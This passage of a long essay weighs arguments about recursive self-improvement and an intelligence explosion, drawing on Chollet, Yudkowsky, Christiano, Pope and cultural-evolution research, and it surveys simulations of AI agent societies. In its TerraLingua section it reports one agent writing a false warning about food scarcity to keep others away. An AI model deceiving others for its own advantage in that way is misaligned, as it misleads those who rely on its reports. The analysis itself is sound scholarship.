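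Mathematics resembles Go more than most research does, because a computer can check every step of a formal proof. AI has progressed quickly in mathematics. Noahpinion mentions an AI model that disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to resolve for 87 years. This is much better evidence than AI's success at Go that machines can make discoveries, although a proof checker cannot determine which questions are worth asking.

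An intelligence explosion depends on whether AI research is similar. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), thinks it is. Researchers can measure exactly how well a new model predicts unseen text. They can also test how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game or how many open mathematical problems it solves. Patel discusses Cindy Wu's objection that choosing a good measure is most of the work, because a model can raise its score without gaining the ability that researchers care about. He answers that real advances show up on many measures at once. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, but it also proved good at predicting text and generating images.

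Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that if AI invented a method that learned from much less data, the method would probably work outside the data centre too. It cites AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, which used one learning method to master both Go and chess. However, AlphaZero had to train separately for each game. A learning method can carry over to a new subject without bringing any knowledge of that subject, so the machine still needs experience in it.

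AI research therefore falls somewhere between Go and rocketry. Its feedback can be exact but is rarely instant, since testing an idea may require training a new model. Patel and a colleague compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and the computing for the study cost tens of thousands of dollars, perhaps as much as $100,000. AlphaGo Zero passed human level quickly, but its trials were nearly free, so it is little evidence of how quickly a machine could improve AI when each trial is expensive.

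### Is progress linear?

Chollet first argued that science progresses linearly in a 2012 essay, *The Singularity Is Not Coming*. In 2017 he wrote that physics had advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, and that mathematics was not advancing much faster than in 1920. He argued that progress stays linear because training takes longer as knowledge grows, researchers specialise more narrowly, and whenever one part of a system improves, another becomes the bottleneck. He again cited communication between researchers as a difficulty in a later interview, excerpted in AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*.

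Yudkowsky and Crivello object that the world economy and output per person have both grown exponentially. This is a good answer to Chollet's general claim that self-improving systems cannot achieve exponential progress in practice. It does not answer his claim about science, because an economy can grow by spreading old inventions as well as making new ones. Yudkowsky broadly agrees with Chollet about recent science. He blames human bureaucracies and thinks physics may also be running out of easy discoveries.

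Progress can look linear in one unit and exponential in another. The number of transistors on a chip has grown exponentially, but the number of times it has doubled has grown roughly linearly. Discoveries in physics have no natural unit, so calling progress there linear is partly a judgement about which discoveries matter most.

Chollet's evidence may support the opposite conclusion about brains, that their supply does limit scientific progress. His 2012 essay states that progress has been linear despite exponential growth in the resources people put into science. Similarly, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that keeping up the usual doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If science needs ever more researchers to keep up its pace, a large new supply of research effort from machines could raise that pace. Chollet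 could still be right if laboratories, computing power or data ran short first.

### Why a feedback loop settles nothing

Chollet notes that self-improving systems are common. Better manufacturing robots help make better robots, larger empires can conquer more territory, and richer people can invest more. Since none of these has grown explosively without limit, he doubts that self-improving AI would. Yudkowsky replies that some feedback loops are much stronger and faster than others, such as the one in a nuclear bomb, where each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others.

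A simple calculation shows how much the strength matters. Suppose an AI makes one improvement, and this helps it make another that is *r* times as large, which helps it make another, and so on. Measured in units of the first gain, the total is

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + …

If *r* is 0.7, the gains are 1, 0.7, 0.49 and so on. They go on forever, but their total never exceeds 1 / (1 − 0.7), or about 3.3. The table compares this with other values of *r*.

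| Size of each gain relative to the one before | Total after 10 gains | Total after 50 gains | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 50 | None |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | 1,164 | None |

Every row describes recursive self-improvement, but only the last describes an explosion. When the ratio is exactly 1, each round adds the same amount, which is the linear progress Chollet describes. Good's argument shows that a loop could exist, and Chollet's examples show that loops often die out or grow slowly, but neither establishes the ratio for AI.

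The ratio could also change. It would fall if the easy improvements ran out, and it might rise if AI took over tasks that had been slowing research down. The calculation leaves out how long each round takes. With a ratio of 0.7, AI could still improve quickly for a while if each round took only a week. With a ratio of 1, progress would accelerate if each round took less time than the last. Even if self-improvement has a limit, AI may improve a great deal before reaching it. AlphaGo Zero improved more slowly as training went on, but by then it was far better than any person.

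According to Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, a runaway process could occur only if models could keep improving their successors, each model produced larger improvements than the last, and friction did not use up the gains. The post predicts large changes in the next few years, but expects friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential. Salvaggio reports that the evaluation group METR estimates Anthropic's models recently improved about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. But a single speed-up does not show how much each further improvement will yield.

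### What Chollet has kept and changed

After criticising one idea of intelligence, Chollet proposed another. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) distinguishes intelligence from skill and defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By this definition, AlphaGo Zero's victories show great skill but not great intelligence, because it needed millions of games to learn.

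In posts from March 2026, which Noahpinion quotes, Chollet wrote that intelligence is a kind of efficiency and has an upper bound. He compared raising it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, since a ball that is already nearly round cannot get much rounder. He thinks smart people are not quite at the bound. He expects machines to be faster and have better memories, but he thinks people can get most of these advantages from external tools.

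This fills a gap in the 2017 essay. Yudkowsky had objected that human variation does not limit possible minds, and Chollet now proposes a limit that does not depend on it. However, even if a perfectly efficient learner can exist in theory, people may not be close to it. And even if they are close, machines could do far more research, because companies can run many copies at once. Smith makes this point about copying, and adds that people in a group can share only the patterns they can put into words.

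In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell criticises the claim about tools. A notebook can store 500 facts, but its owner can think about only a few of them together. He gives the example of AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins from the interactions of many parts at once. Chollet could answer that AlphaFold is itself an external tool that people built and use. But if "tools" include machines that make discoveries, people's access to them does not limit how fast the machines can improve.

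His view of what AI could do for science has changed more. In May 2024 he was still warning that using language models to generate 100 times more low-quality papers would slow science down (quoted in Willison 2024), though this warning was about flooding science with text, not about AI that could invent things. In January 2025 he and Mike Knoop launched Ndea, which they describe as a "factory for rapid scientific advancement" (The Decoder, *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI*). Y Combinator's company profile, *Ndea*, states that faster scientific progress now "hinges on one factor", AI capable of independent invention and discovery.

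Even allowing for the optimism of company profiles, this is a substantial change from 2017, when Chollet thought that better brains would not change the pace of progress. It is not a complete reversal, because the profile also describes technology as something people built together over ten thousand generations, and science could speed up a great deal without an intelligence explosion. But Summify's *François Chollet*, an automated summary of a March 2026 interview, reports that he expects AGI by about 2030 and wants to build systems that improve without human involvement. If the summary is accurate, he now hopes to build part of what he once thought implausible.

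### What the theories of cultural evolution add

Chollet uses the phrase "externalized intelligence" for three different things: external tools, mental mechanisms that people learn from their culture, and the search for solutions by whole populations. Henrich's theory is mainly about the search, and Heyes's is mainly about the mental mechanisms.

Henrich's work strongly supports the view that people depend on knowledge they did not discover themselves, as Lieutenant Strain's party learned in Panama. The theory of the collective brain also explains why a lone genius is a poor model of how invention happens. But Henrich compares groups of people with roughly equal brains and examines the effects of differences in population and connection. Because the brains barely vary, these comparisons can show that culture matters but not that better brains would make no difference.

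Other parts of the theory suggest that brains do limit culture. In the model by Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, brain size limits how much an individual can know, and the biological demands of a larger brain limit its size. Engineers have to pay for electricity and chips, but they don't face the same limits. The model is a simulation, so it is only indirect evidence about real brains and provides no direct evidence about machines.

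Limits on memory and learning may also explain why people who had to study four paper planes did not reliably improve on them, and why large films need so many specialists. A mind that could remember more, or learn more jobs, might get more out of the same culture.

Heyes's theory creates a different problem for Chollet, because it blurs his distinction between brains and their surroundings. Learning to read changes the brain itself, and if she is right about imitation and mindreading too, culture has improved people's minds as well as their tools. This supports Chollet's claim that a brain needs the right upbringing, but it also implies that better ways of thinking can make people more capable. If a cognitive gadget learned in childhood can do this, an engineered improvement might too.

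Heyes does not show how large such an improvement could be. Her theory concerns where human mental mechanisms come from, and a culturally inherited mechanism could be close to the best possible or far from it. To find out whether brains are a bottleneck, researchers would have to give minds of different ability the same tools and accumulated knowledge and compare how much each adds.

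## What set humans apart from chimpanzees

Psychologists have experimented with raising chimpanzees in human homes. In 1931 Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in Gua, a seven-and-a-half-month-old chimpanzee, and raised her for nine months alongside their ten-month-old son, Donald. At first Gua obeyed more spoken commands than Donald did, but he overtook her, and she never learned to speak. In the late 1940s Keith and Catherine Hayes began raising a chimpanzee called Viki, who could say only about four words after years of training.

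Chimpanzees have poor control over their voices, so later researchers taught apes signs or symbols. Nim, a chimpanzee that Herbert Terrace's team raised among people in the 1970s, learned more than 100 signs. But video recordings showed that he often copied his teachers' signs, and his longer strings of signs added little meaning. In 1993 Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues reported that Kanzi, the bonobo who kept track of pretend juice, correctly carried out 72% of 660 unfamiliar spoken requests, compared with 66% for a two-year-old girl. Children of that age soon hold conversations, which Kanzi never did.

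A human upbringing improves some of an ape's abilities, including imitation, but does not give it human ones, so the brain that inherits a culture matters. Yudkowsky also compares humans with chimpanzees in his reply to Chollet, published by MIRI. He argues that if the cleverest people show how far intelligence can go, then the failure of the cleverest chimpanzees to build rockets should show that no human can walk on the Moon.

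### How much changed, and when

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about six or seven million years ago. Human brains are 3.5 times as large as chimpanzees', according to Muthukrishna and Henrich. Brain size is only part of what set humans apart, because Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern people.

Humans also became powerful late in their history. *Socio-cultural brain reprogramming* (Żuromski and Pacholik-Żuromska, 2024) notes that *Homo sapiens* appeared 200,000 to 300,000 years ago, but that a major cognitive change becomes apparent only about 80,000 years ago. Some archaeologists see a more gradual change, because people in Africa were making shell beads well before then. Farming began only about 12,000 years ago, and industry less than 300 years ago. The people who built nuclear power stations probably had much the same brains as people who made stone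 tools 100,000 years earlier.

In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave similar tests to two-and-a-half-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans. The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on tests of space, quantity and causality. On tests of social learning, communication and understanding other people's intentions, the children scored about 74% and the apes about 35%. This suggests that humans differ from other apes mainly in how well they learn from others. But the children had already lived in a human culture for over two years, and the apes had to interact with experimenters of another species.

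Heyes thinks the minds of newborn humans differ only subtly from those of newborn chimpanzees. Studies of apes raised in human homes do not refute this, but they show that the small inborn differences must have very large effects once a child grows up among people.

### Culture that accumulates in other animals

Researchers have found that other animals can also learn skills they do not discover alone. In 2024 Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary a machine that dispensed peanuts. To work it, a chimpanzee had to pick up a wooden ball, hold a drawer open, put the ball inside and close the drawer. None of the 66 chimpanzees worked this out in three months. After the researchers trained one animal in each of two groups, 14 others learned the skill.

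Alice Bridges and colleagues reported a similar result with bumblebees the same year. To reach sugar water, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way and then push a red one. No bee solved the puzzle without help, but five of 15 learned it from a trained bee. In both experiments, people supplied the original solution, and the animals learned it from one another. Neither experiment showed that the animals could build up a skill over generations.

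Evidence from wild chimpanzees fits the theory of the collective brain more closely. Cassandra Gunasekaram and colleagues found in 2024 that populations with similar complex sets of foraging tools tended to have genetic links from past migration. This suggests that techniques spread when females moved between groups, although genetic evidence cannot show what the migrants taught others.

Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argued in 2024 that culture also accumulates in other species, but that human culture is unusual because it is open-ended. The pigeons' routes, for example, improved only until they approached an optimum. An explanation of human success therefore has to show why accumulation continued for so long in humans.

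### Yudkowsky on returns to better brains

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) takes the growth of human brains as evidence that improving a mind brings large returns. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19%. If further thinking would bring little benefit, natural selection should favour a smaller brain that does the same work with less energy, but human brains grew instead.

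The brains of human ancestors grew larger, and Yudkowsky infers from this that improvements in how brains worked made additional brain tissue more valuable. He also sees no sign that evolution took longer and longer to make each improvement. He argues that if natural selection could keep improving brains without foresight, an AI that became good enough at redesigning itself should improve very quickly.

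Yudkowsky acknowledges that the argument gives no figure for those returns. The cultural brain hypothesis offers a rival explanation, that larger brains become more valuable as there is more useful knowledge to learn. Brains could then have grown even if their basic design had not improved much. Fossil skulls cannot show which explanation is right, but the two have different implications for AI. The returns come from a better-designed mind in Yudkowsky's explanation, but depend on a growing supply of knowledge in the cultural one.

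Landing on the Moon also required many people and a way to share what they knew. Yudkowsky accepts that the more population and writing explain this success, the less individual brains do. But he adds that these causes depend on one another. Chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly between their brains would probably still never understand linear algebra. The evidence from the home-raised apes supports this, since access to human culture was not enough for them.

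### Christiano on what evolution rewarded

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, drew a different lesson in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He argues that natural selection had not favoured skill at technology, science or accumulating culture in chimpanzees, so simple changes might have made them much better at these things. Once culture began to affect survival, selection could quickly start to favour the abilities behind it. Richard Ngo quotes the argument at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020).

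AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful from the start. Christiano therefore expects usefulness to rise more steadily, without a long period in which everyone overlooks a simple, powerful change. He still expects rapid progress, and predicts in the essay that the world economy will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

Work on cultural evolution gives Christiano some support. Boyd and Richerson showed with a 1996 model that an ability to learn complex skills by observation may bring no benefit while it is rare, because nobody nearby has a complex skill to copy. Selection could then fail to favour the ability for a long time. Christiano's claim that individuals barely benefit from passing on knowledge is less convincing, because parents benefit when their children survive, and Ngo points out that many altruistic behaviours began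 among relatives.

Culture might also have taken off suddenly even if selection had favoured it all along. Ngo cites work by Lewis and Laland on how long a skill survives when each learner may fail to copy it. If each copy succeeds with probability *p*, a chain of learners lasts on average

1 / (1 − *p*)

generations. The chain lasts ten generations when *p* is 90%, 20 when it is 95% and 100 when it is 99%. Small, steady improvements in copying can therefore greatly increase the time people have to improve a skill before losing it.

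Ngo also doubts that AI developers will notice every important opportunity. Many researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the limits of such networks. Developers also shape most of a modern AI system indirectly, by training it on tasks they can measure. Those tasks may reward something other than what developers want, much as natural selection rewarded survival instead of scientific ability. Ngo gave only a 30% chance that people would continually pursue all simple but powerful improvements to AI.

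In a published chat log (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky mainly objects that Christiano treats steady progress as the default without showing why AI should follow it. He grants that progress towards general ability should look somewhat different when people aim for it. But he argues that evolution, whatever it was selecting for, found a fairly small genetic change that made a mind useful for a far wider range of tasks, so such changes must be possible.

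This is a good answer to the view that abilities can grow only in proportion to changes in design. It does not show that AI developers will find a design change with such disproportionate effects before they have built many useful systems. Yudkowsky also says that brains selected for making hand axes and outwitting rivals could design nuclear plants "with some added cognitive tech that didn't require new brainware". Heyes's gadgets are additions of this kind. If they account for much of the difference between humans and chimpanzees, the genetic change alone produced less general ability than the comparison suggests.

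### Pope and Byrnes on accumulated learning

In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope attributes humans' jump in abilities over chimpanzees to culture. The "sharp left turn" in the title is a sudden leap in an AI's abilities that outpaces its safety training.

Pope argues that in most animals, nearly everything an individual learns dies with it, and only genetic changes carry over. In humans, culture preserves some of what is learned. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second for 20 years, which comes to about 1.2 billion updates per generation. Even if culture keeps only one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. The figures are rough, but they show why passing on even a small fraction of what people learn could matter so much.

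Pope argues that AI training has no comparable waste to remove. Developers put most of their computing power into training one large model, whereas evolution proceeded through billions of brief lifetimes, and most of what was learned in them was lost. Developers often train new models from scratch, but each new model uses far more computing power than the last. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used about 11% as much as the newest, so even perfect reuse of their training would bring only a modest gain.

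One difficulty is that other animals also pass on some of what they learn, as dolphins that forage with sponges show. Pope argues that the amount these animals can pass on soon reaches a limit, so each generation gets a similar head start, while human culture gives later generations an increasingly large one. This agrees with Morgan and Feldman's view but doesn't explain why human culture didn't reach a similar limit. If the cause was a particular invention, such as symbolic language, machines might also be missing an invention that would suddenly let them accumulate much more knowledge.

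Steven Byrnes, who studies AI safety and neuroscience, replied to Pope in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). He agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but thinks Pope explains only one of three things that cultural progress needs. People must produce and transmit ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on what they have selected. Language models can transmit ideas very well, but in January 2025 Byrnes thought publicly available models could not select and accumulate them to any significant degree.

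Byrnes gives the example of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They would come out knowing more mathematics, although they had received no new information. They could judge whether an idea made sense, improve that judgement with practice, and build on the ideas that passed. AlphaZero also improved by itself, but only at games with exact rules. Byrnes expects future AI to develop the broader human ability, probably over a longer period than a single training run.

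AI's later discoveries in mathematics have made Pope's description of early 2025 models outdated, but his argument also concerns subjects such as business strategy and philosophy, where proof checkers can't verify the results. He allows for rapid progress if AI does AI research or collects its own training data. The remaining disagreement is about how much an AI can gain from judging ideas better before it needs more evidence from the world.

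### One jump or several?

The economist Robin Hanson sees the rise of humans as one of a series of jumps to much faster growth. In a 2008 post quoted in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he counted perhaps four, which came with animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about two million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. He suggested from this pattern that the next jump would make the economy double in a week to a month. Yudkowsky objects that people choose different precedents and so reach different forecasts. Four events are also very few, and the last two involved little change in brains.

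Hanson used to think that people have Stone Age minds in a modern world, but he later changed his mind after reading Heyes's *Cognitive Gadgets*. He now thinks that people could have acquired many of their mental abilities recently, and perhaps lost and regained some of them. Human nature could therefore change quickly, even without new technology, and cultural drift could destroy valuable gadgets.

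Hanson goes further than the evidence for Heyes's theory supports. Because cultural evolution is so powerful, he is inclined to assume that it produced any ability it could have produced, whereas Heyes asks for separate evidence about each ability. Still, the example of reading is enough to show that culture can add a new mental mechanism long after humans separated from chimpanzees.

After a species starts accumulating knowledge, which can happen only once, it can keep getting better at it. Yudkowsky considers how much of the gain might come from starting. He imagines 100 million people who each do one unit of work, in a civilization whose success depends on how much work it can combine. If they share nothing, anyone can use at most one unit. If they can combine 1% of their work, the total is a million units, and if they can combine 99%, it is 99 million. Going from no sharing to 1% multiplies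 the total by a million. Going from 1% to 99% multiplies it by only 99, though that would still be an enormous gain.

Yudkowsky doubts that humans are already most of the way across this threshold, and notes that printing seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing had. Henrich and Muthukrishna's theory also predicts repeated gains, since a collective brain can grow, copy more accurately or become better connected. The theory allows for some of these gains to be small, because each also depends on what people can still discover and how much a learner can absorb.

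## Whether culture accumulates among AI agents

Developers train language models on human writing, so a new model starts with more of human culture than anyone could get from a lifetime of reading. AI agents are language models set up to take actions as well as answer questions, so nobody has to teach them what a map or a constitution is. It is less clear whether agents can add to this inheritance and pass their additions on to one another.

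### Transmission and discovery

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compare large models to writing, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. They argue that it is a mistake to see the models as intelligent agents. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number and loses most of the detail. A language model does something similar with a huge body of text. In their view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants.

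Such technologies spread ideas, but Farrell and colleagues think they depend on people to create them. People act on a changing world, revise their beliefs as evidence comes in and set themselves new goals. In early 2025 the four authors thought AI systems were very far from doing this, though they saw nothing in principle to prevent it. Two of them, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, repeat the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*. They add that training a statistical model to do well on average makes it worse at handling rare or genuinely new situations.

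AI's recent results in mathematics count against this view. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 of them, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture is that a problem about satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard even when a poor approximate answer would do (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof*, 2026). According to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the proof checker Lean has certified the proof. The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, said it "invents a completely new bizarre code", meaning a scheme for encoding information.

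The proof also draws on earlier human work, but so do human proofs. If recombination is a main source of human invention, as Henrich and Muthukrishna think, then a result that relies on inherited ideas is no less a discovery. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) discusses research that used the pattern of published papers to predict which discoveries independent scientists would make at almost the same time. A model trained on those papers may be well placed to make some of these discoveries itself. James Evans, who co-wrote the 2025 article, still considers AI a cultural technology, but he and his colleagues now add that AI systems act within culture and change how it develops.

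A discovery becomes part of culture only if others can learn it. When OpenAI released the proof, apparently nobody had yet understood it, and Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without help from AI. Success in mathematics does not show that models can make discoveries equally well in subjects without proof checkers.

### A simulated society

Most AI agents do not change internally after training, so what an agent finds out while working is lost unless the agent records it. Any culture among such agents has to accumulate in shared records. *TerraLingua* (2026), by researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, studies this in a simulated world.

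Twenty agents, all running on the same language model, start on a grid of 50 by 50 squares. Each sees only its immediate surroundings. At every step it takes one action, such as moving, giving or stealing energy, or reproducing, and it can send a message to agents nearby. Agents get energy from food, and they die when they run out of energy or reach the age of 100 steps. They can also leave texts on the grid, which later agents can read, edit, move or destroy. A run ends after 3,000 steps, or earlier if all the agents die.

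In the standard version, food is scarce and lies in a few patches. An agent sees only the current situation, its last action and a short note it wrote to itself. The researchers ran this version and seven variations five times each. The table shows six of the eight versions.

| Version | Difference from the standard version | Average survival (steps) | Texts written per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 1,671 | 5.3 |
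| Unreadable texts | Agents can write texts but not read them | 2,251 | 3.3 |
| No motivation | Instructions give only the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Long memory | Agents see their last 20 steps | 755 | 2.8 |
| Abundance | Agents see their last 20 steps, and food is plentiful everywhere | 419 | 3.7 |
| Creative | Instructions encourage creativity | 108 | 9.6 |

The creative societies barely outlived their founders, because the agents wrote texts instead of looking for food or reproducing. Populations also died out quickly in another version, in which agents used ten units of energy on each text. A longer memory shortened survival too, perhaps because it gave agents too much to process at each step.

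Plentiful food did not save the societies that had it, and their agents were more aggressive and territorial. The researchers think abundance gave agents less reason to cooperate. But these agents also had the longer memory, so the fairest comparison is with the long-memory version. With only five runs of each version, the difference in survival may be due to chance.

To measure accumulation, the researchers had other language models analyse the texts after each run. These models scored each text's novelty from 0 to 5 by comparing it with all earlier ones, and judged which earlier texts had influenced it, so that the researchers could measure the longest chain of influence. The researchers also calculated the texts' complexity from their vocabulary, sentence structure and predictability.

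Most texts added nothing new, and in the standard version only about 0.2% were highly novel. But agents built on one another's work. In one run, early proposals to collaborate led to a formal protocol for sharing energy and then to a detailed master plan, which used information from other agents' maps of food. The longest chains averaged 175 texts in the standard version and 102 with abundance, even though abundance produced about five times the share of highly novel texts. When agents could not read earlier texts, the chains stayed short, and groups had less collective memory and division of labour.

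This is good evidence that agents reuse and extend what others have written, but weaker evidence that their culture improved. Standard societies lasted four times as long as those with abundance, but their longest chains were only 1.7 times as long, so their chains grew more slowly per step. More importantly, Mesoudi and Thornton call a culture cumulative only if it improves, and none of the measures tested whether later texts worked better than earlier ones.

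Some texts were useful, such as path markers that helped later agents find food. Others were harmful, such as one agent's false warning that food was scarce in the south, which it wrote to keep others out of its way. The longest-lived societies in the table were those whose agents could not read any texts. The researchers suggest that these agents had less to process. Shared knowledge did not clearly help agents survive here, unlike the local knowledge that helped the Cuna in the rainforest of Panama.

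The agents' inventions were also not entirely their own. One group created a "collaboration wiki" by step 30, but the underlying model had presumably learned about wikis from human text. Boyd and Richerson's stricter condition would require agents to develop something that no single agent could have produced alone. *GlossoGen* (2026) comes closer to showing this. It reports that agents developed new languages and passed some of them on to agents that could not construct them alone, much as chimpanzees learned from others to work a peanut machine. The researchers consider these the ingredients for cumulative culture, which would also require such innovations to keep accumulating over generations.

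### What agents copy outside the laboratory

In June 2026, thousands of AI agents left notes for one another on a small public wiki while answering timed questions about public statistics. Each agent worked for an hour or two and remembered nothing afterwards, so only the wiki could carry information from one group to the next. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) uses the wiki's complete record to compare what agents wrote with what they could have seen beforehand. The analysis covers 1,201 usernames.

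The wiki had no index, so agents found existing pages mainly through a list of the latest edits. An agent had about a one-in-five chance of choosing a page that accounted for 20 of the last 100 edits. Recent activity mattered much more than past popularity. Pages with ten recent edits were about eight times as likely to attract a newcomer as pages with one recent edit that a similar number of agents had used. When pages had similar recent activity, it made little difference whether a few agents or 50 had already written there.

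Agents also copied one another's names, which they assembled from pieces such as "Scout" and "Helper". De Marzo and colleagues simulated newcomers who copied 93% of their pieces at random from the last 30 names and invented the rest. The simulation reproduced how common the different pieces were. Similar models fit the rise and fall of human first names.

For wording, the researchers looked at pairs of forms that do the same job, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth question. The probability that an agent writes form A is

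P = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B)ρ

where ρ is the share of form A among the examples in view. The number μ_A is the chance that an agent writes A after seeing only B, and μ_B is the chance that it writes B after seeing only A. De Marzo and colleagues interpret these as the model's own habits. Together they averaged 0.09 for terms the agents had coined on the wiki and 0.28 for matters such as capital letters and number formats.

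These habits could gradually erase a new practice. Suppose each generation of agents learns only from the notes of the one before, and the first generation's writing differs from what the model's habits alone would produce. On average, each generation loses 9% of the remaining difference for a coined term and 28% for a convention such as capitalization. After ten generations, about 39% of the difference would remain for the coined term and 4% for capitalization. The formula does not include quality, so a better practice would fade as fast as a worse one.

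However, neither "R4" nor "#4" is better, and people also copy arbitrary conventions from those around them. The study did not test whether agents preferred correct answers to wrong ones, so they may be able to recognise improvements when it matters. Finding improvements was harder, because by the end 88% of the wiki's 3,769 pages had no links from other pages. A useful page could therefore survive but be hard to find once newer edits replaced it on the list. Copying still helped the agents by giving them a shared vocabulary and leading them to the same pages.

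### Whether one model supplies enough variety

In Henrich's equation, large populations do better because learners can copy the best of many different attempts. Agents that copy whatever they see get little of this benefit, however many there are. The benefit also shrinks if their attempts are very similar. If the spread of results halves, the gain from copying the best attempt halves too. A population of 1,000 would then have to grow to a million to make up for the loss.

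Agents built on one model share its habits and blind spots, so a million of them probably supply much less variety than a million people. *TerraLingua* tried to add variety by giving agents different personalities, but the agents' texts were just as complex on average without those differences. Giving agents different information or tools might work better.

Choosing a different model might also help culture accumulate. In a 2024 experiment described in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), Vallinder and Hughes had agents play a game in which one player can give something up to benefit another. After each of ten generations, the more successful half survived and advised newcomers. Cooperation increased among agents built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decreased among those built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and did not reliably increase among those built on Google's Gemini 1.5.

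These models are now old. The experiment also had no comparison group without selection, so each model may have tended to change strategies in a particular direction when it wrote new ones. But if so, a population built on a single model would be especially likely to drift in that model's direction. Farrell and colleagues suggest building "society-like" systems in which different models debate and combine their perspectives. Limiting contact could also preserve variety, since groups of language models, like the human groups in the remedy game, seem to innovate most when they are only partly connected.

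### AI inside the human collective brain

AI agents can also contribute to a culture that they share with people. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that the model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and that human mathematicians substantially improved on its result within weeks. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the model's mathematical tools already existed, but apparently nobody had used them on this problem. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thinks people had probably made less progress because they believed the conjecture was true. In this case AI added variety by pursuing an approach that experts had neglected.

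AI could also reduce variety. Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, extend Henrich's model to people who learn with AI. Some use AI as a complement, asking for suggestions but doing most of the work themselves, while others use it as a substitute and let it do most of the work. Both uses reduce α, the amount by which learners typically fall short of the expert they copy, and β, the spread of their results. In the main example, complementary use reduces α by 20% and β by 5%, while substitution reduces both by 50%.

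Populations that adopt substitution do better at first, but those that adopt complementary use overtake them after 18 generations. Henrich's equation helps explain why. The table applies it to 1,000 learners who all use AI in the same way, where β is the spread of results without AI.

| α/β without AI | Change per generation without AI | With AI as a complement | With AI as a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
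| 5 | +2.48β | +3.11β | +1.24β |
| 7 | +0.48β | +1.51β | +0.24β |
| 8 | −0.52β | +0.71β | −0.26β |

Complementary use speeds up accumulation because people copy more accurately and still produce nearly as many exceptional results. Substitution halves the rate at which a skill changes, whether it was improving or declining.

Individuals still have a reason to choose substitution. When the ratio of α to β is 5, the average learner falls short of the expert by 4.4β without AI, 3.5β with AI as a complement and 2.2β with AI as a substitute. People in the model tend to adopt the AI habits of those who do better, so substitution spreads even though it leaves fewer outstanding performers for the next generation to learn from.

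Zhong and colleagues' remedy is a form of cultural group selection. They divided 1,000 simulated people into three groups. At first, nobody in one group used AI, 10% of another used it as a complement, and 10% of the third used it as a substitute. In one run, when people chose someone whose AI habits to copy, they chose from their own group 85% of the time. The group that began with complementary use eventually outperformed the others, and its habits spread to them. Without group boundaries, substitution took over. In a larger set of runs with different reductions in α and β, complementary use spread only when more than about 90% of this copying was within groups.

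Zhong and colleagues therefore recommend preserving boundaries between organisations and training a variety of AI models on different data. Such boundaries may be hard to maintain, because people in rival organisations often use the same AI systems. Morin's objection that human groups have long mixed with one another also applies here. The model may also overstate the benefit of boundaries. In its grouped version, people learn skills only within their own group, however often they copy AI habits from outside it, so the model does not count the techniques that stronger boundaries would keep them from learning.

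Zhong and colleagues assumed the reductions in α and β rather than measuring them. They cite a 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser, which found that generative AI made individuals more creative but their work more alike. This supports the idea that AI reduces variety, but it does not show what happens over many generations. The effect also depends on how long a generation lasts. If substitution halved progress in each round of learning but let people complete two rounds in the time one once took, it would not slow progress overall.

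The model's most important omission is discovery by AI, since its AI only helps people learn from one another. The Erdős result shows that AI can give people something new to build on. Even if people's work became less varied, they could still progress faster if AI supplied enough good ideas that they would not have had themselves.

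## AI systems that help to build their successors

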